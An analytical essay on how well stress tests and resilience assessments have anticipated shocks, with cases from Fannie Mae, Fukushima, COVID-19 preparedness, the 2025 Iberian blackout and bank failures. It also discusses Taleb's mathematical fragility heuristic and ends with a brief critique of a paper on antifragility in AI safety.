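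### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

OFHEO had published every equation in its test, so outsiders could rerun it. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) did so in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business.

To pass, a company had to keep positive capital through ten years of stress and hold another 30 percent to cover management errors. The law required OFHEO to relate the stress to the worst losses in any sizeable region, and OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the scenario followed their path in that region from 1984 to 1993, rising 2 percent over the first ten quarters and later falling 11 percent from peak to trough. After 2006 the national index fell by almost 18 percent. The gentle start probably weakened the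 test as much as the shallow fall did, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan, and the scenario was mild in those years.

The model of how borrowers behave was also out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even when Frame and colleagues fed in the house prices that followed, the model's two-year default rate for the end of 2007 was about 0.5 percent, compared with a real rate of 2 percent. In the old data, people who had borrowed more than 90 percent of a home's price were about four times as likely to default as people who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were sixteen times as likely in recent data.

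Frame and colleagues then worked out when the test would first have required more capital for these guarantees than the legal minimum of 0.45 percent of the loans.

| Default model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | About early 2007 |
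| Updated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other additions | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The earliest date in the table depends on hindsight, since nobody in 2006 knew what house prices would do next. The column with OFHEO's own prices avoids this problem. Updating the model would have brought the warning forward by nine months, and adding the new variables would have brought it forward by fifteen.

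The mild scenario is unsurprising if past data do not determine the size of a future shock. The law required OFHEO to look for the worst regional experience on record, and no national fall in house prices as large as the one after 2006 had occurred since the indices began. Frame and colleagues do not fault the test for this. They point out that a regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies could never fail, but that the cost might exceed the benefit. They do blame OFHEO for the scenario's ten quarters of rising prices.

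Their results also imply that, even with the best model and the true house prices, the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital. This is because OFHEO tested only the loans on the books on the day of the test. More than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not include them. Congress's auditors had advised against adding future business because any forecast of it would be speculative. That is a fair reason, but other people took a test of existing loans as a verdict on the companies. In 2002 the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, writing in the Fannie Mae Papers series, concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

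Frame and colleagues blame the law and politics for OFHEO's leaving the model unchanged for years, which none of the four premises explains. OFHEO had to disclose enough for anyone to reproduce the test, so every change required a new round of public rulemaking. It also depended on Congress for its budget, and the companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Because of full disclosure, the companies also knew exactly which risks the test missed and could take more of them, a problem that arises in assessing banks but not storms.

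Taleb was not reassured, and wrote in 2006 that Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite". By his account, its large staff of scientists had deemed the dangerous events unlikely. His warning proved right, but as with Sornette's warnings about bubbles, we can't tell from one success how many sound institutions would have looked the same to him.

### The wave at Fukushima

When Japan licensed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 1966, the plant's engineers assumed that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. Reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, so they were safe by all three estimates. On March 11, 2011, the sea rose to about 14 or 15 metres around them and flooded the emergency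 generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

The original figure is a clear example of estimating the size of the next shock from a short record. The later ones are harder to excuse. Paté-Cornell complained that the designers had ignored the tsunamis of 869 and 1611. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, based on a government panel's opinion that a great tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench offshore. TEPCO asked a committee of engineers to study the question further and built nothing in the meantime. The data and the geology had together produced an estimate close to the actual height, and the failure was in the company's response to it.

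Acting on the 2008 tsunami calculation might not have saved the Fukushima Daiichi plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state was not liable, because a sea wall built to that calculation would probably not have kept the water out. The real earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation, and water also came over the eastern side, where the calculated level was lower. The dissenting judge thought that making the buildings watertight would have worked. If he was right, the plant could have been protected without knowing which side the water would come from.

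Onagawa, a much less well-known nuclear plant, was closer to the earthquake. Its owner had built it 14.8 metres above the sea, reportedly because an engineer named Yanosuke Hirai, who had the tsunami of 869 in mind, insisted on at least that height. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, which left a margin of less than a metre. The reactors shut down safely.

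### Who was ready for a pandemic

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first with 83.5 points out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Within three years COVID-19 had killed more than a million Americans and about 200,000 people in Britain. Both countries had done worse than many that ranked far below them, including New Zealand, which ranked 35th and kept deaths very low.

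Much of the gap comes from what the index measured. It drew on 140 questions about subjects such as laboratories, laws and written plans, which a researcher can check from published documents. It is much harder to score whether a government would use its laboratories promptly or whether the public would follow its advice. The overall ranking also obscured weaknesses that the index did measure, since the United States came first despite ranking near the bottom for access to health care.

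Several early studies went further and found that countries with higher scores had more reported deaths per head, but the comparison was unfair in two ways. First, reported deaths depend on how well a country counts them. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million to the virus, and one has good laboratories and records 900 of the deaths, while the other records 200. The better-prepared country appears to have more than four times the death rate. Second, the virus was far more dangerous to the old, and rich countries with high scores tend to have old populations.

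In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and co-authors corrected for both. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, whether or not anyone had recorded them as COVID-19. They then divided each country's figure by the number it would have had if each of its age groups had died at the same rate as in a reference country. On this measure, countries with higher scores did better, even after allowing for income. The result is encouraging but not very robust. It did not hold when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which lean more on reported deaths, and several of the co-authors had worked on the index.

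Even if the corrected result is right, it describes an average across countries. The ranking could still be very wrong about the countries at the top, and the people who relied on it in Washington and London cared about their own country.

Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, concluded in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed they could not stop a flu virus from spreading, so they concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to preventing transmission. In its 2017 risk register, the government estimated that a flu pandemic would kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that any other new infectious disease would kill up to 100.

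The list of risks included a new disease, but its expected death toll was too low by a factor of about 2,000, because SARS and MERS had killed hardly anyone in Britain. Yet in 2016 officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus like the one that causes COVID-19, and the exercise had raised the question of quarantine and contact tracing. As at Fukushima, the plan did not change even though someone inside the organization had worked on a shock close to the one that came.

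### The Iberian blackout

Power grid operators state openly which shocks they plan for. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid has to keep working after the loss of any single component, such as a line or a power station. Stopping at one makes sense because nobody can prepare for every combination of failures. A grid of 1,000 components has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million triples.

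At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, the whole national load in each case. Some areas waited 16 hours for power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributed the collapse to a series of circumstances that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This explanation favors the operator, because it would put the event outside the rules the operator had to meet.

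The collapse began with voltage that was too high. Besides the power that does useful work, an alternating-current grid carries *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between lines and equipment. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and the voltage rises unless other equipment absorbs the surplus. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so when a plant's output fell, it absorbed less and the voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, put the ratio at about a fifth for a typical setting, so a 500-megawatt drop in output removes about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption.

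A European panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout. The following sequence of events comes from *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes in which power swings to and fro across the grid. Operators calm them by reconnecting lines and cutting exports, which also raises the voltage. |
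| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts. |
| 12:32:57 | Protection equipment disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 megawatts. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts. |
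| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage for the plants that remained. The Granada group alone had been absorbing 165 units.

When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, below the usual European ceiling of 420 and well below the 435 that Spain allowed on occasion. Protection equipment often responds to the voltage inside a plant or its local network, which can be too high while the main grid looks normal. Albustami and Taha explain that operators' standard checks cover power flows and main-grid voltages after each single failure, but leave out the levels at which the plants' own protection acts. The choice of what to measure weakened the assessment at least as much as the limited list of failures did, because an operator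 could check every single failure on the list without seeing that one of them would set off the next.

Spain's limit for acceptable voltage was part of the problem. Depending on their age, power plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, so the grid's voltage could be within the limit but almost high enough for plants to be allowed to disconnect. Many disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection too low. Shunt reactors, large coils that staff in Spain switched by hand, were among the equipment that might have brought the voltage down. About 58 percent of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

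Automatic load shedding, the grid's last line of defence, worked as designed but did not help. It responds to a shortage of generation, which shows up as falling frequency, by cutting off customers until demand matches supply. But this also lightens the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek 2026) lists further plant trips right after the shedding began. The defence plans assumed that the grid would fail through low frequency, so they added to the overvoltage. According to the panel's simulations, more rotating machinery would not have prevented the loss of step either. Such machinery steadies the frequency, and many commentators said Spain lacked it.

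ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the overvoltage event as the first of its kind. However, EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that voltages in Spain had repeatedly exceeded their limits before and had often caused plants to disconnect. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and they have an interest in blaming the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, just as the operator has an interest in blaming circumstances. The European panel was more balanced, since it had a member from Red Eléctrica but its two leaders came from grid operators that the blackout had not affected. Power Magazine reports that the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe. Bialek also says that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. The individual causes were all familiar, then, but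 nobody had listed the sequence that combined them. Albustami and Taha similarly conclude that the minute-by-minute path would have been hard to predict but the weaknesses were visible.

They also built a tool that looks for such chains by calculating how close each possible event would bring every plant to its cut-off. They tried it on a simulated grid of 2,000 nodes, in a strained state like that of April 28. The tool flagged the drop in output that sets off the collapse, along with 45 of the 73 other events. A full simulation confirmed that 33 of those were dangerous and found no dangerous events that the tool had missed. That is impressive, but they designed the tool after the blackout to detect the mechanism behind it, and it doesn't cover other kinds of collapse, such as those caused by overloaded lines. It also needs data that operators often lack. In their benchmark tests, the tool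 could not clear any event as safe using measurements from the main grid alone, because 98 percent of the plants had too little data.

### Bank capital in 2020

Preparation has also seemed to help. After 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital, and the common equity of the largest American banks rose from about 5.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12 percent at the end of 2019. The Federal Reserve's annual stress tests were part of the reason. In the scenario it published in February for the 2020 test, unemployment peaked at 10 percent, but the pandemic pushed it to nearly 15 percent in April. No large American bank failed that year, and only four small ones did.

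The scenario did not include a pandemic, but banks still had their capital buffer when one came. Capital absorbs losses whether they come from bad mortgages or from loans to closed restaurants, so this looks like good evidence that a bank can prepare for a shock it has not imagined.

The pandemic was a weak test of the banks' capital because they hardly had to use it. Congress spent more than two trillion dollars on relief in March 2020 alone, much of it on payments that let households and businesses keep up with their loans, and the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of bonds. In June the Fed estimated that the large banks' capital ratio would fall from 12 percent to between 9.5 and 7.7 percent, depending on the path of the recession. That estimate left out the stimulus payments and the extra unemployment benefits. The ratio instead rose to about 13 percent by the end of the year.

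If those estimates are roughly right, the banks would on average have survived without help, though some would have come close to their minimum. But the estimates come from the same kind of model as the stress tests, so they aren't independent evidence that the tests were sound, and we can't observe how the banks would have fared in 2020 without the relief money.

Government support has accompanied American stress tests since the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the Treasury and regulators tested the 19 largest banking groups and published the results, and many people credit the exercise with restoring confidence. Frame and colleagues note that the test was credible largely because the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money itself.

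### The bank runs of 2023

At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had plenty of capital by the official measure, about 12 percent. But it had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond bought for $100 that pays 1.5 percent is worth only about $76 once new bonds pay 4.5 percent. Accounting rules let SVB leave these losses out of its capital as long as it intended to hold the bonds to maturity. By the end of 2022, the uncounted losses were about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity.

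The Federal Reserve's stress tests would not have revealed Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates. The bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024, and the severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 had short-term rates near zero, as in 2008. The bank's bonds would have kept or gained value under those conditions. For 2023 the Federal Reserve added a second set of market conditions with higher inflation, but applied it only to the trading books of the very largest banks.

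Regulators had considered rising rates, however. The Federal Reserve's milder scenario included a rapid rise in 2013 and 2015, though a 2018 law let it drop that scenario. In guidance issued in 2010, regulators told banks to estimate for themselves how sudden changes of 3 and 4 percentage points would affect them. The Federal Reserve raised its rate by 4.5 percentage points between March 2022 and February 2023, so the shock assumed in the guidance was unusually close to the real one.

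SVB did run such calculations, and the results breached its own limits. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure, the bank responded by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money, which lowered the reported risk. A conditional assessment also depends on the honesty of whoever chooses its conditions, which none of the four premises covers.

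The speed of the run on SVB had no precedent in earlier bank runs. About 94 percent of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit, and the depositors talked to one another. The liquidity rules for the largest banks, which did not fully apply to SVB, assume that ordinary companies will withdraw 40 percent of their uninsured deposits in a 30-day crisis. SVB lost about a quarter of all its deposits on March 9 and expected to lose another 100 billion dollars the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85 percent in two days.

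Signature Bank failed the same weekend, and First Republic failed in May. Other banks with similar bond losses survived, but the government had guaranteed every deposit at SVB and Signature, and the Federal Reserve had begun to lend against bonds at their face value. As in 2020, government support makes it hard to say how many of the survivors were robust.

### Do stress tests copy the last crisis?

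Taleb calls scenario analysis and stress testing a "sucker's method" because people usually base the scenarios on the past or on a theory that seems to make sense. In his data, large past losses do not predict later ones. Barth and Schreft make a related complaint that, after a financial crisis, legislators tend to pass laws aimed at preventing a replay of it.

Some stress tests have copied their scenarios from past crises. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) took the house prices in its test directly from the 1980s. American unemployment peaked at 10 percent in October 2009, and it peaked at the same level in the Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2020, 2022 and 2023, because the Fed's published guidelines call for a peak of at least 10 percent. In a 2009 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rodrigo Alfaro and Mathias Drehmann compared past banking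 crises in many countries with scenarios a tester could have based on each country's own history. Output had weakened before only about half of the crises, and it generally fell further than in the scenarios.

Stress tests have also given false reassurance. In an assessment dated August 2008, the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested Iceland's banking system was resilient. The country's three big banks collapsed that October. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, four months before the state needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed the next European test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October.

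Whether it matters that a stress test copies a past crisis depends on what the test makes banks do. A scenario modelled on 2008 led American banks to hold more capital, which is useful in many kinds of crisis, including a pandemic. The same scenario did nothing to reduce the risk from SVB's bonds, and it may have done harm, since preparing for falling rates gives a bank a reason to buy long-term bonds. Taleb is right about the scenarios but dismisses the method too quickly. Testers could also focus less on whether a bank passes and more on how fast its losses grow as the scenario gets worse, as Taleb and co-authors later proposed.

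### Assessments that nobody hears about

Most of these cases, like the disasters that Sornette and Chernov collected, drew attention only after something went wrong, so they can't show that resilience assessments are worthless.

Resilience assessments that hold up get little attention, so the number of well-known failures doesn't show how often assessments fail. Twenty spectacular failures, for example, could come from 1,000 assessments of which 98 percent held, or from 40 of which half held. The little-noticed successes include Onagawa and the ordinary days on which a European grid loses a line or a power station and the lights stay on.

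Many assessments are never tested by a serious shock, so they cannot be counted as successes or failures. Others lead to actions that change the outcome. If a regulator finds a weak bank and makes it raise capital, and the bank then survives a recession, it is hard to prove that it would have failed without the extra capital.

Famous failures can refute a claim of certainty, as Fannie Mae's collapse refuted the assessment that the risk was "effectively zero". But measuring how often assessments hold requires choosing the cases before knowing how they turned out.

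There is little evidence on how resilience assessments fared when a shock came. One example is the comparison of countries by Ledesma and co-authors, since the index had scored nearly every country before the pandemic. For banks, Òscar Jordà and colleagues assembled data on 17 rich countries going back to 1870. They found that banking systems with more capital did not have fewer crises, but their economies recovered faster. This fits 2020 and 2023 rather well, when capital did not prevent the shock but made the damage easier to repair.

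Nuclear power allows a rougher check. International safety advisers set a target for existing plants of no more than one accident with severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of about 20,000 years, so if they just met the target there should have been about two such accidents. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is roughly consistent with the target. Fukushima counts once, although three reactors melted down, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. But three accidents are also compatible with a true rate as low as one per 24,000 years of operation or as high as one per 2,600, and some counts add smaller accidents. The rate is also an average over very different plants, so a resident of the coast in 2010 could not have used it to judge whether Onagawa or Fukushima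 Daiichi was safer.

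## Measuring fragility instead of forecasting shocks

Taleb thinks people usually cannot know the probability of a rare shock, but can find out now how a system would respond to a larger shock. His constructive advice relies on comparisons between systems. In 2010, for example, nobody could have given a reliable probability of a 14-metre tsunami on Japan's north-eastern coast. But anyone with the site plans could have seen that such a wave would be higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi's first four reactors and lower than the ground at Onagawa.

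### Accelerating harm

A system is *fragile* if the harm it suffers grows more than proportionally as the shock grows. A coffee cup survives a thousand small knocks and breaks at the first big one. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, argue that anything that has lasted must be like this, because small shocks vastly outnumber large ones. The Earth, for example, has about 8,000 harmless tremors a day. Similarly, the harm from a fall can't be proportional to its height. If it were, and a 30-foot fall were fatal, a one-millimetre drop would do about a nine-thousandth of the fatal harm, and pacing around the living room would kill someone within hours.

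This explains why harm accelerates but not at what point. It also implies that almost everything is fragile over some range, so an assessor learns little from hearing that a bridge is fragile. The assessor needs to know the size of shock at which harm begins to accelerate and how fast it then grows.

Taleb's test for this takes three calculations. Let *x* be the size of the shock in a chosen scenario and *f(x)* the outcome, with losses counted as negative, so that *f(x)* is −*L(s, x)* in the earlier notation. Let *d* be a change in the size of the shock. Then

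*H* = [*f*(*x* + *d*) + *f*(*x* − *d*)] / 2 − *f*(*x*).

If a larger shock adds 10 to the loss and a smaller one reduces it by 10, *H* is zero. If the larger shock adds 30 and the smaller one still reduces it by only 10, *H* is −10. A negative *H* means harm accelerates around *x*.

Taleb works through an invented example in *Where Most Economic Models Fragilize and Blow People Up*, an appendix to *Antifragile*. A government expects unemployment to average 9 percent over three years and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. So

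*H* = (−75 − 550) / 2 + 200 = −112.5 billion.

The government may be right about average unemployment and still underestimate the average deficit. If unemployment is equally likely to be 8 or 10 percent, the expected deficit is about 312 billion, not 200 billion. If unemployment has a 50 percent chance of being 9 percent, as forecast, and a 25 percent chance each of being 8 or 10 percent, the expected deficit is about 256 billion. The deficit forecast is too optimistic in both cases, and the government can discover this without knowing what might push unemployment up.

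Taleb also thinks the test works with a poor model. An inaccurate ruler can still show whether a child is growing, and a model that misjudges every loss may still show that losses are accelerating.

### Taleb and Douady's definition

*H* detects fragility, but Taleb and Douady define it through probability distributions. Let *X* be an outcome such as a firm's yearly profit, *p* its probability density, Ω the centre of the distribution and *K* a breaking point below the centre. They use two averages:

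*s* = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *p*(*x*) *dx*, taken over all *x* below Ω

*ξ* = ∫ (Ω − *x*) *p*(*x*) *dx*, taken over all *x* below *K*.

The average shortfall from the centre, *s*, counts good years as zero. A second measure, *ξ*, counts only the shortfalls in years beyond the breaking point *K*. Fragility at *K* is ∂*ξ*/∂*s*, the rate at which *ξ* rises as *s* rises.

Suppose a firm breaks even on average, its profit follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 million dollars, and a loss of 3 million would ruin it. Then *s* is about 399,000 dollars and *ξ* about 4,400. If the standard deviation is actually 1.1 million, *s* is only 10 percent larger, but *ξ* is about 10,600, more than double. As with the flood wall, a small percentage error in estimating ordinary variation leads to a much larger percentage error in estimating extreme losses.

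People seldom know the distribution of the outcome that worries them, but they often know what it depends on, as a deficit depends on unemployment. Taleb and Douady's main theorem covers this case. If *Y* = *f*(*X*), then *Y* is more fragile than *X* at the corresponding breaking point exactly when a weighted total of the second derivative, *f*″, is negative. *f*″ is negative wherever harm accelerates. For a breaking point far enough from the centre, the weights are positive in the tail and negative close to the centre, so *Y* is more fragile than *X* if *f* is straight near the centre and bends downwards in the tail.

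The theorem connects the definition to the test because *H* is approximately *d*²*f*″(*x*)/2 when *d* is small. Taleb and West note in *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) that this approximation is poor when *d* is large, so they calculate the difference directly.

Fragility also depends on the breaking point, *K*. Taleb and Douady point out that one exposure can be more fragile than another at a mild breaking point and much less fragile at a severe one. They call a payoff robust if its fragility stays under a chosen limit at *K* and at every more severe breaking point.

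Antifragility is more than the reverse of fragility, because it requires robustness to bad outcomes as well as gains that grow with variation on the good side. A venture that might go bankrupt is therefore fragile, however large its possible gains. An investor who keeps 80 percent of a portfolio in cash and puts the rest into risky ventures comes closer to antifragility, because a crash can take away at most 20 percent of the portfolio and the gains have no fixed limit.

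Taleb and West limit antifragility to a single variable and a certain range. They apply it to cancer drugs, which a doctor can give in two equal doses or in a high dose followed by a low one. On one of their curves, a dose of 8 units has 10 percent of the maximum effect, while doses of 6 and 10 average 25 percent, so varying the dose increases the effect. A dose of 12 has 86 percent of the maximum effect, while doses of 10 and 14 average only 73 percent, so varying the dose reduces it.

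### Banks and public debt

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012) applied the test to stress tests in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper that does not represent the Fund's own views. One of their examples of accelerating harm is the French bank Société Générale, which discovered a rogue trader's position of 49 billion euros in January 2008 and sold it within three days, losing 6.4 billion. They argue that ten smaller sales over several weeks would have cost much less, because a huge sale drives down the price the seller gets.

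They began with an ordinary stress test of 12 large American banks. The scenario was almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which left output 10 percentage points below the forecast. They then made conditions better and worse by one and two *mean deviations*. A mean deviation is a variable's average distance from its mean. In one version they changed credit growth, credit losses and income together. The table shows results for six of the banks, in percentage points of Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality capital a bank holds against losses.

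| Bank | Change in capital in the ordinary test | Rank (1 = worst) | *H* at two mean deviations | Rank (1 = most fragile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −18.6 | 1 | −2.6 | 6 |
| 6 | −15.1 | 2 | −0.7 | 10 |
| 2 | −13.7 | 3 | −12.3 | 1 |
| 3 | −8.5 | 7 | −6.6 | 2 |
| 7 | −1.6 | 10 | −3.1 | 5 |
| 9 | +2.3 | 12 | −0.01 | 12 |

An ordinary stress test would flag Bank 6 but not Bank 3. However, conditions slightly worse than the scenario would hurt Bank 3 far more than slightly better ones would help it, while for Bank 6 the two effects nearly cancel. This difference matters to a supervisor who is unsure how severe to make the scenario.

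The size of *d* mattered as well. If a curve bends steadily, doubling *d* multiplies *H* by about four. For Bank 2 it multiplied *H* by six, so the losses were accelerating faster at larger deviations. When Taleb and colleagues varied economic growth alone, Bank 8 looked very slightly antifragile at one mean deviation but not at two.

Taleb and colleagues also tested the public debt of seven countries and found all of them fragile to weak growth. In the central scenario, debt rose by 26 percent of national income in Country A and by 24 percent in Country G, so A looked slightly worse. When growth was two mean deviations lower than in that scenario, debt rose by a further 29 percent of national income in A and 80 percent in G. They took each country's mean deviation from its own history, so some of the difference may come from more erratic growth in G rather than from debt that accelerates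 more sharply as growth weakens.

These results show that *H* can rank banks and countries differently from an ordinary stress test, but not that its ranking is more accurate. The paper appeared in 2012 and its scenario ran to 2016, so its rankings could not yet be compared with what happened. The losses came from a model, and the analysts had built some of the acceleration into it by assuming that a bank's borrowing costs rise faster as its capital falls. If that assumption was wrong, *H* measured a feature of the model that the banks did not have. Taleb and Douady write that the heuristic outperforms stress testing and all other common measures of risk, but they support this with mathematics and examples, not a record of failures it predicted.

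### Whether the test avoids the four premises

The test that Taleb and Douady call "model-free" and "probability free" avoids some of the difficulties of assessing robustness in advance, but it is not the absolute assessment those terms suggest. It needs no estimate of how often a shock comes, so a short record matters less. It also doesn't need a list of causes. A calculation of what happens to a bank that loses 30 percent of its deposits applies whether depositors leave because of a rumour, a war or something nobody has thought of. Many events affect a system through the same few channels, which are easier to list than the events.

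But the list of channels can also be incomplete. Taleb and Douady accept that their heuristic cannot detect a variable that the model leaves out, such as the risk that an option's seller will go bankrupt. Testing variables one at a time can also miss how they combine. For Bank 2, the separate values of *H* for credit growth, credit losses and income, at two mean deviations, add up to −2.9, but *H* is −12.3 when all three worsen or improve together.

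An assessor also has to choose the right outcome to measure. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent, like the one in the Silicon Valley Bank example, is worth about 95.5 dollars when new bonds pay 2 percent, 87.2 dollars when they pay 3 percent and 79.7 dollars when they pay 4 percent. Around 3 percent, *H* is therefore about +0.4, so the bond's price passes the test, but a bank full of such bonds can still fail in a run. Silicon Valley Bank's actual portfolio consisted largely of mortgage bonds, whose prices respond less favourably to changes in interest rates. Harm that grows steadily can also be ruinous. Someone with all their savings in one company's shares has an *H* of zero at every price, because each one-dollar fall in the price loses them the same amount, and they can still lose everything.

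The result also depends on the range *d* and on a correct response function *f*. Suppose an insurer has 600 million dollars and fully insures every house in a town. A flood does 100,000 dollars of damage to each house it reaches, and the planner's scenario is a flood reaching 4,000 houses. Here *f* is the outcome for one flooded owner after the insurer has paid.

| *d* | Outcome if the flood reaches 4,000 − *d* houses | Outcome if it reaches 4,000 + *d* houses | *H* |
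|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0 | −25,000 dollars | −12,500 dollars |

At 8,000 houses the insurer owes 800 million dollars and can pay only three quarters of it. A planner who stops at *d* = 2,000 finds no fragility, although the next flooded house would exhaust the insurer's money. A larger *d* reveals the problem only if *f* includes the insurer's reserves. If the planner assumes that insurers always pay, *H* is zero no matter how large *d* is.

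Taleb and Douady give an insured house as an example of robustness, and state that they assume the insurer is not itself a source of risk. That assumption is reasonable for a kitchen fire but not for a flood that reaches the whole town. In September 2008 AIG could not meet the demands of the banks that had bought its credit default swaps, and their protection held only because the American government rescued AIG.

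The ruler analogy has the same limits. A ruler whose marks are all a tenth too far apart will show that a child has grown, but one that stretches with the weather may not. One of the corresponding conditions that Taleb and colleagues set out is that the model's error must not change direction over the range tested. A model that omits the insurer's reserves is exactly right up to 6,000 houses and increasingly wrong beyond that, so no test run on it can detect the bend.

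Taleb and colleagues recommend repeating the test with different ranges to make it more informative, but add that there is no obvious point at which to stop, because the relationship between shocks and outcomes may be almost limitlessly complex. They warn that the tester "should never have a pretence to complete knowledge" of this relationship. By their own account, the test gives a conditional assessment, but its conditions, such as the size of an insurer's reserves, are often easier to check than a forecast of when the next great flood will come.

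### Antifragility and AI safety

Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that work on AI safety should aim for antifragility. They object to treating robustness as something developers establish once, before release, because attackers keep finding new methods and the conditions of use keep changing. The paper builds on the model in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, which Hyunin Lee also co-wrote. In that model, a decision maker picks the best plan for a distorted picture of the world.

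Jin and Lee measure the cost of the distortion by a *robustness gap*,

Δ = *V*(π*) − *V*(π†).

*V* is a plan's average value in the real world, π* is the plan that is really best, and π† is the plan that looks best in the distorted picture. Here, a Black Swan event means a large gap between the *V* of π* and the *V* of π†. This is quite different from Taleb's meaning, because the gap compares two averages. A company that always chooses a mediocre product over a much better one has a large gap, even if nothing dramatic ever happens.

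Jin and Lee first prove that there is no gap if the world has only two possible situations or the decision has only one step. They then prove that in any environment with at least three situations and two steps, one can construct a distorted picture whose best plan is catastrophically bad in reality. They conclude that Black Swan events are inevitable in any sufficiently rich environment.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second theorem is about what can happen, not what must happen. The theorem is also too broad as stated, because if every action in an environment brings the same reward, no plan is worse than any other and no distortion can create a gap. Lee and colleagues originally showed only that distortion changes which plan is best in some environment of this kind, not that the change is catastrophic.

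Jin and Lee then give a lower bound for the gap. Suppose that:

1. The decision maker misjudges the value of the really best plan by at most *ε*.
2. The decision maker misjudges the value of the chosen plan by at least *c*.
3. The chosen plan looks better than the really best one by at most *δ*.

Then Δ is at least *c* − (*δ* + *ε*). For example, developers might value the best plan at 95 when it is really worth 90, and choose another that they value at 98 but that is worth only 58. Here *ε* is 5, *δ* is 3 and *c* is 40, so the gap must be at least 32. The actual gap, 90 − 58, is also 32.

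The proof is sound, but its second condition is that the chosen plan is much worse than it looks, which is what an assessor most needs to find out. Jin and Lee justify this condition by the theorem about constructing distorted pictures, which shows only that it can hold. They also argue that AI researchers disagree so deeply about extreme risks that at least one camp must be wrong. That is true, but another camp may be right. Their better evidence is that researchers have repeatedly discovered kinds of attack that most of them had considered impractical, though this supports the claim that such gaps are common, not that they are inevitable.

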